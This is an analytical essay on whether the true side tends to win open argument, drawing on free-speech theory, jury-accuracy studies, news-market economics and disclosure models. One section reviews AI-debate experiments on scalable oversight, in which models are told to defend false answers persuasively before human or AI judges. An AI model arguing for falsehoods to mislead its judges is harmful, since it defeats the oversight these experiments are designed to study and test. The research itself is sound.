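# Whether truth has an advantage in open adversarial argument

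## What would it mean for truth to have an advantage in argument?

Truth has an advantage in argument if the side that is right tends to win when opposed sides argue openly before someone who has to decide. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, credit the belief that truth has this advantage with motivating free speech protections, rules on media ownership and the adversarial system of justice.

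The idea that truth has an advantage in argument is most familiar as a defence of free speech, which holds that true opinions will beat false ones in open competition if nobody suppresses the false ones. This defence goes back to John Milton in 1644, and John Stuart Mill developed it in *On Liberty*. Adversarial courts apply the idea to single cases, with a lawyer for each party and a neutral judge or jury choosing between them. In *The Adversarial Myth*, Gorod (2011) attributes the American commitment to this method to a belief that it is the surest route to truth. The newest form is AI debate, a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right.

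All of these settings have the same two roles. An advocate is anyone who argues for a fixed side and gains if the judge adopts it; economists call such a person a biased sender. The judge is whoever decides after hearing the arguments, including a juror, a newspaper reader or an AI model. An advocate may be honest, but she has the same incentive to win whether or not the facts are on her side, and when two parties contradict each other about a fact, one of them is wrong. Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge, concluded in his lecture *The Search for Truth* (1975) that truth and victory are incompatible for a considerable share of the lawyers trying cases at any given time. Any advantage truth has must therefore come from the process of arguing or from the judge, not from the advocates' motives.

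Truth has an advantage in argument if the true side wins more often than the false side when the two are equally skilled and equally resourced. Equality matters because a brilliant lawyer with a large budget may win with either side of a case, and her victories then reflect her skill and budget. To tell which strengths belong to truth, we can ask what an advocate would keep if she switched sides. She would keep her talent and preparation time, but a photograph showing that the light was red would still support the side she left. Truth's advantage therefore includes better evidence but not a better lawyer.

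Accuracy gain is the rise in the judge's share of correct decisions over a stated baseline, such as when she decides alone or hears only one side. Truth advantage compares the two advocates with each other. People who argue about whether "truth wins" often switch between the two measures.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who believes that truth wins in open argument could mean any of these:

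1. The true side wins more than half the time.
2. Judges decide better after hearing both sides than after hearing one.
3. Judges decide better after hearing both sides than they would have alone.
4. True beliefs spread through a population over time and false ones die out.

A win rate above half is a low standard for truth, because it only requires the judge to do better than chance, and most judges could do that without any help from advocates.

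How debate compares with hearing one side depends heavily on which side is heard. Experiments on AI debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Often the experimenters assign that answer at random, so half the time the system defends a falsehood. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that beating this baseline amounts to showing that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That result is worth knowing, but it is unsurprising.

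In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) set up a fairer contest. Their AI proposer chose and defended its own answer, and the judge heard either the proposer alone or the proposer and a critic. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, because a judge who approves everything would otherwise look accurate whenever most answers are right. But the critic was free to agree with the proposer, so its role was closer to giving a second opinion than to arguing the other side.

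Deciding alone can also be a misleading baseline. If the advocates have read a document that the judge has not, she will probably do better after listening to them. But she might have done just as well by reading the document, in which case none of the gain came from the two sides arguing against each other.

It is hard to say what success would mean for the claim about beliefs spreading, because there is no single judge and no moment of decision. *Facts and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 2009), a legal scholar's critique of the free speech tradition, treats it as an empirical claim that a proposition's truth does a good deal to explain whether people accept it. Schauer imagines a society of one hundred people in which twenty hold a true belief, ten hold the opposite false belief and seventy have no view. In a second society, forty hold the true belief, fifty hold the false one and ten have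 no view. The second society has twice as many people who are right, but only 44% of those with an opinion are right, compared with two thirds in the first, so it is unclear which society knows more. A defender and a critic of open debate could both cite a change from the first to the second as proof.

### A hundred disputes

Suppose a judge hears 100 disputes between evenly matched advocates, each with one true side and one false side, and the true side wins 75. This result alone doesn't show whether the arguing helped, because the judge might have chosen the true side just as often without it.

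| | Right if she decides alone | Right after hearing both sides | Accuracy gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who knows little about the subject | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| Judge who knows the subject well | 85 | 75 | −10 |

Truth won 75 disputes before each judge. When a judge has to pick one of two sides, truth wins whenever she decides correctly, so 75 is also the number of disputes she decided correctly. It doesn't show how she would have decided without the advocates.

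Argument can favour truth and still make a judge less accurate. Let *p* be the share of disputes that she would get right alone, *a* the chance that she switches to the right answer after hearing the arguments if she starts out wrong, and *b* the chance that she switches to a wrong answer if she starts out right. Her accuracy gain is (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*, which is positive only if *a*/*b* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). Both judges in the table fit *a* = 0.75 and *b* = 0.25, a ratio of 3. The judge who starts at 60% needs a ratio above only 1.5, so she becomes more accurate. The judge who starts at 85% becomes less accurate because she has few errors to correct and many right answers to lose, and would need a ratio of nearly 5.7 to break even.

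Her mistake is letting the debate replace her own opinion instead of weighing the two together. An ideal reasoner would not do this. The receiver in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model processes all information correctly and without effort, so the worst any persuader can do to her is tell her nothing. Experiments are needed to find out whether actual judges come close to that.

One recent experiment produced results similar to those in the table. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 debate obscure developments in science and technology, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. When Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, was the judge, the figure fell from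 85.3% to 79.0%. The AI judge still chose the true statement far more often than the humans did, but only the humans became more accurate after reading the debates.

Both numbers call for caution. The people started below 50%, the score expected from a coin toss, in a sample that the researchers had balanced so that about half held a mistaken general belief about the topic. They finished less than 8 points above 50%. The AI judge's decline could be due to chance (*p* = .068), and another model, GPT-5.2, rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, so a judge that starts with a high score does not necessarily get worse after hearing the arguments. Hearing a single advocate did not help people, whose score went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

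A judge can also be right most of the time when truth has no advantage. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever one AI system tells her, with the system free to choose which answer to argue for. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would be right equally often, even though she would have believed a wrong answer just as readily.

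To catch this, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure how much better an AI system does with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for the false one. In the simplest version, they take the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing the system defend it, and subtract the logarithm of the probability that she gives the false answer after hearing the system defend that. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

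### What might favour each side

*Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, one that is stronger in the hands of whoever is right, at least under ideal conditions that may never occur. Rhetoric is symmetric because either side may have the better speaker, and over many contests each should win about half. Frankel held a similar view of the courtroom. He wrote that the litigator's devices do expose dishonest witnesses, but that to a considerable degree they are "equally lethal for heroes and villains".

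What could make argument asymmetric? What follows is a set of hypotheses, and some of them may turn out to be weak or wrong.

Truth may benefit from facts that the judge can check, since an advocate whose claim is true can point to the document or rerun the calculation. A false story also has to stay consistent with everything else the judge might learn, and each further question could expose a contradiction, whereas a true story is already consistent. AI debate relies on a related conjecture, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Penalties for lying, such as a perjury charge or a ruined reputation, could also help, but only if someone is likely to discover the lie.

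An honest advocate is limited to what happened, which may be dull or complicated, while a dishonest opponent can invent whichever version listeners will accept most readily. That version will often be one that fits what they already believe or would like to believe. Schauer lists several reasons why people accept a proposition that have nothing to do with whether it is true: the speaker's charisma or authority, agreement with the hearer's earlier beliefs, repetition, pictures, and the pleasure of believing it. Both sides can use some of these, but a person who is free to make things up can tailor the message to them more closely.

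False claims may also be easier to make than to check. If inventing a claim takes a minute and checking it takes an afternoon, one side can make more claims than the other can answer. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their model excludes this problem by assuming that nobody can drown out a rival with useless messages. That is a reasonable simplification for a model, but it doesn't describe online comment sections well.

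### Why real disputes seldom settle the question

It is hard to measure truth's advantage by counting how often the true side won across many actual disputes, because for most disputes nobody knows which side was true independently of the argument itself.

Criminal trials show how hard it can be to tell whether the truth won. Gross and O'Brien write that false convictions are invisible, so we do not know how often they happen, in what sorts of cases, or why. In an abstract in the American Judges Association's *False Conviction & The Death Penalty* (2014), Samuel Gross and other colleagues wrote that there is no systematic way to determine whether a conviction is accurate; "if there were, these errors would not occur in the first place". DNA tests have revealed the right answer in some cases, but those cases are unusual, and it is hard to generalise from them to a trial that depended on one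 witness's memory.

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, Spencer (2006) distinguishes two meanings of a "correct" verdict. On a procedural view, a jury that acquits a guilty man because the prosecution's evidence was thin has decided correctly. On what Spencer calls the omniscient view, the jury has made an error because the man committed the crime. The claim that adversarial argument finds the truth requires the omniscient meaning.

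Spencer had no correct verdicts to check against, so he compared juries' verdicts with those the presiding judges said they would have given. The two agreed in 80% of cases in a study of trials from the 1950s and in 77% of cases in a study from 2000–2001, compared with the 62% expected by chance. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p*, independently of one another, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². An agreement rate of 77% then implies that *p* is about 0.87 or about 0.13, because two people who are usually both wrong agree as often as two people who are usually both right. Spencer takes the higher figure, accepting that it may overstate how accurate juries are. He adds that judge and jury hear the same evidence, so their errors are probably not independent, which is a further reason to think the figure is too high.

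Judge and jury sat through the same adversarial trial, so their agreement cannot show whether they would have been more or less accurate under another procedure. Even a good estimate of their accuracy would not show whether the adversarial procedure improved it.

Public controversies are worse because many of them mix facts with values, and the value part may have no true side to count. We also can't treat whichever opinion survived as the true one, because truth would then win by definition. Phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, would also have counted as true in the nineteenth century, when, as Schauer notes, it was a great success with both scientists and the public.

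Researchers therefore tend to construct disputes whose answers they know and the judge does not. Carro and colleagues wrote true and false statements on 100 subtopics. Elasky and colleagues used programming problems with automatic tests, and visual puzzles with hidden solutions. Knowing the answers lets researchers measure truth advantage and accuracy gain directly, but the disputes are less realistic. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that a procedure that does well in such tests may work only on questions that have an answer key. Experimenters also often tell an AI model to defend the wrong answer, and must hope that it does so about as well as a system that was really trying to deceive.

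## Does free competition between ideas favour true ones?

Lawyers use the term "marketplace-of-ideas thesis" for the belief that true opinions beat false ones in open competition. They usually trace it to John Milton's *Areopagitica* (1644), John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The three texts make different claims, and only Milton predicted that truth would win.

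### Milton, Mill and Holmes

Milton was attacking an order of Parliament that required books to be licensed before printing. He asked, "Who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" but gave no examples. His confidence was partly religious. He wrote that truth is strong "next to the Almighty" and needs room but no help from licensers.

A little later he admitted that, to eyes clouded by prejudice and custom, a new truth looks "more unsightly and unplausible than many errors". This is compatible with his earlier statement if people tend to reject a new truth at first and come to accept it through argument. In the previous section's formula, Milton's readers begin with a low *p*, so argument can make them more accurate even if it corrects them only slightly more often than it misleads them. A licenser, though, judges a book before anyone has argued about it, when a new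 truth is least attractive.

Milton's "free and open encounter" between truth and falsehood was also narrower than the phrase suggests. He refused to tolerate Roman Catholicism or anything "impious or evil absolutely", and he accepted fire and the executioner as remedies for books found to be mischievous or libellous. He mainly wanted to protect debate between Protestants who disagreed about doctrine and church discipline.

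Mill wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. He put his hope in people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, but he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood.

Mill's main argument starts from the fact that people are fallible. Anyone who silences an opinion because she is sure it is false treats her own certainty as absolute. Mill considers the objection that governments levy taxes and fight wars on fallible judgment, so they might as well suppress dangerous errors on fallible judgment too. He replies that presuming an opinion true because nobody has refuted it, despite every opportunity, is very different from presuming it true in order to prevent anyone from refuting it. He says that even Newton's physics would deserve less confidence if nobody were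 allowed to question it. Physicists later did question it and replaced it with a better theory, which supports his point.

Mill's argument is about when people are entitled to be confident, and it doesn't establish how often they will be right. The legal scholar Stanley Ingber (1984), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, points out that if nobody can be certain of having found the truth, nobody can confirm that discussion finds it. That is a serious problem for anyone who cites Mill as evidence that truth wins, but it matters less for questions where researchers can check people's beliefs against a measurement or a record.

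Mill had other reasons for wanting opposition. He thought that two conflicting doctrines usually each contain part of the truth, so suppressing one loses its part. He also thought that a true belief nobody contests becomes a "dead dogma", which people repeat without knowing the grounds for it or even quite what it means. Someone who holds a true belief and hears the best objections to it may keep exactly the same belief and gain no accuracy, but she now understands why she is right. Mill adds that she should hear the objections from people who believe them, because her own teachers will present a weaker version. A barrister or an AI system defending an assigned side would not meet this standard, although Mill accepts an invented devil's advocate where no real opponent exists.

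He also conceded that the freest discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because partisans reject a truth more violently when an opponent proclaims it. He said the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander". If most of an audience has already taken sides, a public debate could harden the views of most listeners while informing a few.

Holmes's dissent defended people convicted under the Sedition Act of 1918 and, according to the National Constitution Center, sentenced to twenty years in prison. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions, and only Justice Louis Brandeis joined the dissent. Holmes called persecution for opinions "perfectly logical" for anyone who has no doubts. But he wrote that people who have seen time overturn many fiercely held beliefs may come to think that the best test of an idea's truth is its ability to "get itself accepted in the competition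 of the market".

Schauer distinguishes two readings of Holmes's claim that competition is the best test of truth. On the first, winning the competition is what makes an idea true, and phrenology's success already counts against that. On the second, competition is a method for finding truths that exist independently of it, so its reliability is a factual question. A third reading, that the best test available may still be a poor one, seems closest to Holmes's tone, since he called the arrangement "an experiment, as all life is an experiment".

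Holmes made an exception for speech that threatens immediate harm and leaves no time for a reply. Ingber objects that this protects speech only while it is ineffective. Holmes himself described the material he wanted to protect as a silly pamphlet by an unknown man, so protecting it required little faith in competition between ideas.

| | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Milton | Truth wins a free and open encounter | Fair contests that falsehood wins |
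| Mill | Nobody is entitled to confidence in an opinion that others may not attack | A way to justify confidence without hearing objections |
| Holmes | Acceptance in open competition is the best test of truth | A test that separates true from false more reliably |

None of the three was thinking mainly about checkable facts. Schauer notes that Milton seems to have written *Areopagitica* because he failed to get a licence for a pamphlet on divorce, that Mill's examples include belief in God and the morality of killing tyrants, and that the early twentieth-century American cases concerned anti-war and anti-capitalist advocacy. Mill exempted mathematics, where he thought there was nothing to be said on the wrong side. So a rumour that survives the publication of a birth certificate is evidence against a claim these writers hardly made. It is still a problem for their view, because one would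 expect truth to do best on questions that a document can settle.

### The market analogy

Holmes's metaphor suggests an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Speakers offer competing claims, and anyone may join in.
2. Listeners compare the claims and accept those that seem best.
3. Speakers whose claims find no takers change them or give up.
4. The claims that survive are mostly true.

Competition improves bread because customers can taste it and bakers who sell bad loaves lose money. For competition to favour true ideas in the same way, listeners must be able to tell which claims are true and must prefer them.

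Listeners can often hear a claim for free, but it takes attention and effort, and may cause some friction with friends who disagree. A false claim may well require less money, attention and effort than a true one, and cause less friction. Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, add that people who buy information usually agree to pay before they know what it will be, and may be unable to tell whether it is true even after receiving it.

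Economists know that when buyers cannot judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones. Suppose an accurate news report costs 10 to produce and is worth 12 to a reader, while an invented one costs 1 and is worth nothing. If readers could tell them apart, accurate reports would sell. If they can't, and half of all reports are invented, a reader will pay at most 6 for any report, which is the average value. At that price, the accurate reporter loses 4 on each sale and closes down, while the fabricator makes 5.

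Reputation can prevent this, but only if readers eventually find out who was right. A weather forecaster's customers find out the next day, but readers of a prediction about the effects of a trade treaty may wait ten years, and by then there will be several explanations of what happened.

The harm from a false belief often falls on someone other than the person who holds it. A person who is wrong about which mushrooms are edible has a strong reason to find out, but a voter who is wrong about trade policy has almost no reason to, because her one vote will hardly ever decide an election, and if it does, millions of other people share the consequences. Her belief may still matter a good deal to her social life, so sharing her friends' opinion could be a sensible choice for her even if it is false. The harm comes from many people making the same choice.

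People can use accurate information without paying for it. A newspaper that spends a year exposing a corrupt mayor benefits residents who never buy a copy, so it may not recover the cost of the investigation. Competition alone therefore tends to produce too little of this kind of work.

Goldman and Cox examine the thesis that people will possess more truth in total when the market alone regulates speech. They conclude that the thesis fails because of what competitive markets maximise and because markets are imperfect. Even a perfect market would supply whatever buyers were willing to pay for, given their incomes, whether that was truth or horoscopes.

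The analogy also describes ordinary markets badly. Joo's *The Worst Test of Truth* (2014) observes that lawmakers regulate information more aggressively in markets than elsewhere, through securities rules and fraud laws, because they assume that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth. Schauer gives the example of diet earrings, advertised as a way to lose weight, which would need no regulator if truth reliably prevailed. Ronald Coase's earlier paper, *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), found no fundamental difference between the two markets that would justify trusting the government to regulate one and not the other. The parallel could support regulating speech more or regulating goods less.

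Ingber argues that the thesis that free competition favours true ideas assumes people with very different lives can recognise the same truth and can judge an idea apart from how it is presented. He thinks both assumptions are implausible, and that a market with expensive mass media and unequal access to them favours ideas that already have powerful supporters. Few public controversies are therefore fair tests of whether truth has an advantage, since a falsehood may win because it is better funded. Ingber offers no remedy, because he finds the proposals for government intervention unworkable and dangerous.

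These criticisms weaken the market analogy more than Mill's argument, which relies on the correction of errors and needs no price mechanism. Competition could also favour true ideas even if the analogy is a bad argument for that claim. Whether competition gives people better information depends partly on what they want from it.

### Readers who like to be agreed with

The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Marketplace of Rationalizations* (2023), starts from the idea that people often want to hold a particular belief but cannot simply decide to, so they need reasons that look respectable. When many people want the same belief, others can earn money or status by supplying those reasons. Competition rewards whoever makes the belief easiest to defend, and the belief's truth helps only to the extent that it makes the belief easier to defend. A columnist who supplies these reasons well may be clever,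 well informed and careful about individual facts.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, in *The Market for News* (2005), modelled what competition does when readers like news that confirms their opinions. A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the true effect of a government policy on employment is 0, and readers' opinions about the effect are spread evenly from −10 to +10. Each reader dislikes inaccurate reports and also dislikes reports that contradict her. If *r* is the figure a newspaper prints and *b* is her opinion, her displeasure is

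*r*² + (*r* − *b*)²

The first term is the penalty for inaccuracy and the second is the penalty for disagreement. The sum is smallest when *r* = *b*/2, so every reader's favourite report is halfway between the truth and what she already thinks. These favourites range from −5 to +5.

A single newspaper that wants to sell to everybody will print 0, the middle of public opinion, because any other figure would annoy readers at one end more than necessary. It prints the truth because the truth happens to lie there.

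With two newspapers, each chooses a figure and then a price, and every reader buys one of them. If both print 0, they sell the same product and undercut each other until neither makes a profit. If they move apart, each gains readers who would hate to switch, and can charge them more. In this example, the price each can charge is proportional to the gap between the two figures. But a newspaper that moves too far loses readers in the middle. These two pressures balance when one prints −7.5 and the other +7.5, which are both more extreme than the figure even the most partisan reader would have chosen.

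Competition has therefore made every reader's newspaper less accurate, even though readers care about accuracy and nobody is censoring anything. The result depends on readers having different opinions. If they all leaned the same way, both newspapers would slant that way and competition would only lower the price.

A reader who buys both newspapers and averages their figures gets 0, which is correct. She does far better than someone who reads only one, but this is partly because the example is symmetric. If the true figure were 4, the newspapers would print −5.5 and 9.5, and her average would be 2, which is still much closer to the truth than either newspaper's figure.

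Reading both sides helps more when newspapers slant by leaving things out. Suppose ten facts bear on a dispute, five for each side, and a newspaper has room for five. A balanced newspaper might print three from one side and two from the other. Two partisan newspapers would print all ten between them, so someone who reads both learns more than a reader of the balanced one. Someone who reads only one of the partisan newspapers gets a badly distorted picture. Mill's disinterested bystander is like a person who reads both. The effect of competition on a whole population therefore depends on how many people read both, and in the model most people don't want to.

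Competition can also reduce the amount of reporting. In *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* (2020), Julia Cagé compared French counties where a new local newspaper appeared between 1944 and 2014 with similar counties where none did in the same years, after checking that both groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The new newspapers took readers and revenue from existing ones, which then employed fewer journalists. Having more newspapers was associated with fewer articles, less hard news (on subjects such as politics and economics) and lower election turnout. These effects were concentrated in counties with fairly homogeneous populations. Entry had little effect where people differed more and newspapers could serve different readers.

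American evidence on turnout points the other way. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011), Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied openings and closings of US daily newspapers between 1869 and 2004 and found that an additional newspaper raised turnout in presidential and congressional elections by about 0.3 percentage points. Both findings could be right, since a first newspaper brings news to a place that had none, while a later one may mostly divide the existing readership.

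Neither study shows whether people came to believe more true things. Turnout is a poor measure of this, because false stories can also lead people to vote. Cagé's figures on journalists and articles are more relevant, and they count against the idea that adding competitors necessarily improves the supply of information. However, a smaller newsroom could in principle print fewer errors.

### Better than a censor

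Defenders of free speech have a good reply to much of this, which is that open discussion only has to do better than the alternative. *Does free speech 'inevitably' lead towards truth?* responds to Emerson Sykes, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who had written that the marketplace metaphor had outlasted its usefulness. Greg Lukianoff, of the free speech organisation FIRE, argued that the claim that free speech inevitably leads to truth is a straw man. He said free speech is "necessary but not sufficient", since nobody can discover a truth that nobody is allowed to say. Nadine Strossen, a former ACLU president, argued that the public gets closer to the truth through vigorous exchange than through control from above.

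Strossen borrows a question from the law professor Melville Nimmer. If public acceptance is not the best test of an idea, what is? Nimmer thought the only alternative was acceptance by some smaller group, and then one has to say which group and why anyone should trust it.

Open discussion need not be more accurate than official rulings at every moment. Suppose officials would rule correctly on 80 of 100 disputed claims, while the public gets 70 right after open argument. Once the officials have banned the opposing view, nobody can show them which 20 claims they got wrong. But if each year of discussion corrects a tenth of the public's remaining errors, its 30 errors fall below 20 after four years.

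That calculation assumes that discussion never persuades anyone to give up a true belief. If the public also loses one true belief in twenty each year, it gains 3 and loses 3.5 in the first year, and it never catches up with the officials. The argument therefore depends on how quickly discussion corrects false beliefs compared with how quickly it removes true ones. Mill believed correction was faster. His evidence was that most human opinion and conduct is rational, which he thought only the correction of errors could explain. This is suggestive, but it doesn't separate the effect of argument from that of experience, and Mill said both were necessary.

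Strossen cites the theory that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2020 officials and experts condemned it, and major news outlets and social media companies suppressed it. By the spring of 2021 it was being taken seriously as a hypothesis. Wherever the virus came from, the episode shows that authorities can close a question too early. It is weaker evidence that free competition favours true ideas, because private companies that compete in the marketplace of ideas did much of the suppressing.

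Distrust of officials may be a stronger argument for protecting false speech than any theory about truth. Schauer thinks the marketplace thesis is factually implausible, but he still finds it hard to object to protecting false statements in election campaigns, since a party in power could use a ban on falsehood to punish its challengers. This argument would hold even if truth had no advantage. It is weaker where officials have less to gain from punishing the speaker, which is one reason the same legal system can leave campaign speeches largely alone but prosecute someone for selling earrings as a diet aid.

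The comparative defence claims much less than Milton seemed to promise. Lukianoff grants that the metaphor cannot explain why some bad ideas, such as the theory that the Earth is flat, survive overwhelming evidence. He sees the main benefit of free speech as finding out what other people think and why. That is worth knowing, but a society could know it even if most of its members held false beliefs.

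The defence is also most convincing when the only alternative is a censor. Lukianoff considers the marketplace a very good model for higher education, where scholars argue and retest until they have eliminated many false claims. *The real marketplace of ideas (1996)* rejects the parallel between public argument and scientific research. One difference is that scientific journals turn down most submissions and expect authors to show their methods. American trial judges can also exclude relevant evidence if it is much more likely to prejudice a jury unfairly than to inform it. Goldman and Cox treat such rules as a challenge to the market thesis that private and government controls both leave people with less truth than a free market would. Both sides may still argue in a courtroom or a journal, but somebody decides what counts as evidence and makes sure that each side gets a turn.

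## When do opposed advocates reveal the truth in economic models?

A trial is easier to model than a public debate because each side speaks and then one judge decides. Economists have compared two opposed advocates with a single advocate, and with a neutral investigator who gathers the evidence. They reach different conclusions because they assume different things about who has the evidence, how hard it is to find or distort, and how well the judge understands the advocates' motives.

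Many of the models assume hard evidence, which an advocate can withhold but not forge, so whatever she shows is true. A bank record is close to hard evidence, unlike a witness's account of a conversation. The best outcome is full revelation, in which the judge learns everything relevant that the advocates know. Even then, the judge can decide wrongly if neither advocate knows a crucial fact.

### When each fact helps someone who has it

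If a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof and both have all the relevant documents, each shows the ones that help their own side, so the judge sees them all. She can be completely naive, taking the documents at face value and never wondering what either party left out.

Opposed advocates are the most favourable case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985), which examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The truth comes out in this case because, for every fact, some party who has it gains by showing it. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's more general version, full revelation is the only equilibrium (the only outcome in which nobody would gain by acting differently) if there is always an advocate who wants the true state of affairs known.

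A sophisticated judge may not need to hear from the builder. Suppose the homeowner has a repair invoice for some amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and the judge knows this. If she awarded the average, 50, when a homeowner showed no invoice, every homeowner with an invoice above 50 would show it. Silence would then mean an invoice of 50 or less, so she would award 25, and everyone with an invoice above 25 would show it. The reasoning continues until she awards nothing for silence and every homeowner with an invoice above 0 shows it. A suspicious judge therefore learns the full truth from one advocate, and hearing a second would not make her more accurate.

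But to reason this way, the judge must know that the invoice exists, roughly what it could contain, and which way the homeowner wants her to decide. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition may be unnecessary when the judge is both sophisticated and well informed, and that it isn't generally enough when she is neither. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for her lack of sophistication and information. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism.

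Both remedies can fail when only one side holds a fact. Suppose an injured driver sues a car manufacturer that has an internal memo admitting its brakes are faulty. The driver would gain by showing the memo but doesn't have it, and the manufacturer would lose by showing it. Their interests are completely opposed, but the condition fails because neither side both has the memo and benefits from releasing it, so a naive judge will never hear of it.

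A sceptical judge may do no better. If she doesn't know whether such a memo was ever written, a manufacturer that is hiding one looks the same to her as a manufacturer that never had one, so its silence doesn't change her beliefs. A better lawyer for the driver won't help either, unless the lawyer can force the manufacturer to hand over its files.

### Splitting the difference

In many lawsuits the parties can keep producing evidence for as long as they are willing to pay for it. A plaintiff can commission valuations from several experts and call only the one who gives the highest figure, so the testimony can be slanted even if each expert is sincere.

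In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996), Froeb and Kobayashi model a jury that treats such evidence as a random sample and starts with prior beliefs that favour one side. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (2009), describe this jury's rule as averaging what the two sides submit.

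An example shows why averaging can work. Let each expert's valuation fall anywhere within 10 of the true value, with every figure in that range equally likely. The plaintiff commissions *n* valuations and shows the highest. On average, *n* random points divide the range, which is 20 wide, into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the highest valuation lies one gap below the top. Its expected distance above the truth is

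10 − 20/(*n* + 1) = 10(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

If the plaintiff commissions nine valuations and shows only the highest, his figure will on average be 8 too high. If the defendant also commissions nine and shows only the lowest, his figure will on average be 8 too low. A jury that splits the difference will then be right on average, even if it doesn't know that either side selected its figure.

The errors cancel only if both sides search equally hard:

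| Plaintiff's valuations | Defendant's valuations | Average error of the jury's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.5 too high |
| 9 | 1 | 4 too high |
| 9 | None | 8 too high |

A defendant who can afford only one valuation cannot choose among several, so his figure is correct on average. The jury gives it the same weight as the plaintiff's carefully chosen figure and awards 4 too much. That is half the error the jury would make if it heard only the plaintiff, but a neutral investigator who averaged the same ten valuations would do much better, because that average would have no bias.

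Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, confirmed the general point in a model where the two parties search for evidence one piece at a time. Even though the court treated their submissions even-handedly, the outcome could still be biased if searching was cheaper for one party, or if the possible evidence was lopsided, for instance because an honest valuation is more likely to come out far too high than far too low.

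Whether two equal advocates beat a neutral investigator depends on how the evidence is distributed. In the example with nine valuations a side, the jury's figure has a typical error (standard deviation) of about 1.3, although the jury sees only two of the 18 valuations. An investigator who averaged all 18 would have a typical error of about 1.4. The advocates do slightly better because all figures within a fixed range are equally likely, which makes the extreme ones the best guide to where the range lies. If the valuations instead followed a bell curve with the same spread, extreme figures would be mostly luck, and the jury's typical error would rise to about 2.4 while the investigator's stayed at 1.4.

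Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared adversarial and inquisitorial courts with the costs of gathering evidence included. Their adversarial court relied on the difference between the two sides' most favourable evidence, and their inquisitorial court used the average of a neutral sample. Neither court did better in every case. The parties had the advantage of knowing more about the dispute, while the investigator had the advantage of being neutral.

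### Silence and the burden of proof

Sometimes an advocate has no evidence to show, and the judge can't distinguish her from one who is hiding evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1997) compares an arbitrator who hears two self-interested parties with one who investigates for himself. In the model, hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties.

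That result is surprising, since the parties hide evidence and the investigator does not. A simplified version shows where the gain can come from. Two people, Ann and Bob, claim the same painting, and each is equally likely to own it. Ann has kept good records, so she has a 90% chance of finding conclusive evidence of who owns it. Bob has a 30% chance. Each will show the evidence only if it supports their own claim.

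An arbitrator who investigates alone has a 60% chance of finding the evidence, which is the average of Ann's and Bob's chances. If he finds nothing, he tosses a coin. Overall, he is right in 80% of cases.

An arbitrator who hears the parties can do better by drawing an inference from their silence. If Ann owned the painting, she would very probably have proved it, so when neither party presents evidence, he should award it to Bob. He then makes a mistake only when Ann is the owner and her search has failed, which happens in 5% of cases.

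Lawyers would say that Ann bears the burden of proof, because she loses if nobody proves anything. In this example the whole gain comes from placing the burden on her. An arbitrator who heard both parties and tossed a coin when neither proved anything would be right 80% of the time, the same as the investigator. If he put the burden on Bob, he would be right only 65% of the time.

Shin attributed the superiority of the adversarial procedure to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the one before. In the example, Ann's good records let her prove her case more often when she is right and make her silence more revealing when she is wrong. If Ann and Bob each had a 60% chance of finding the evidence, a hearing would be right 80% of the time, no better than the investigator in this simplified version. Making Ann better informed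 and Bob worse informed by the same amount raises the figure to 95%.

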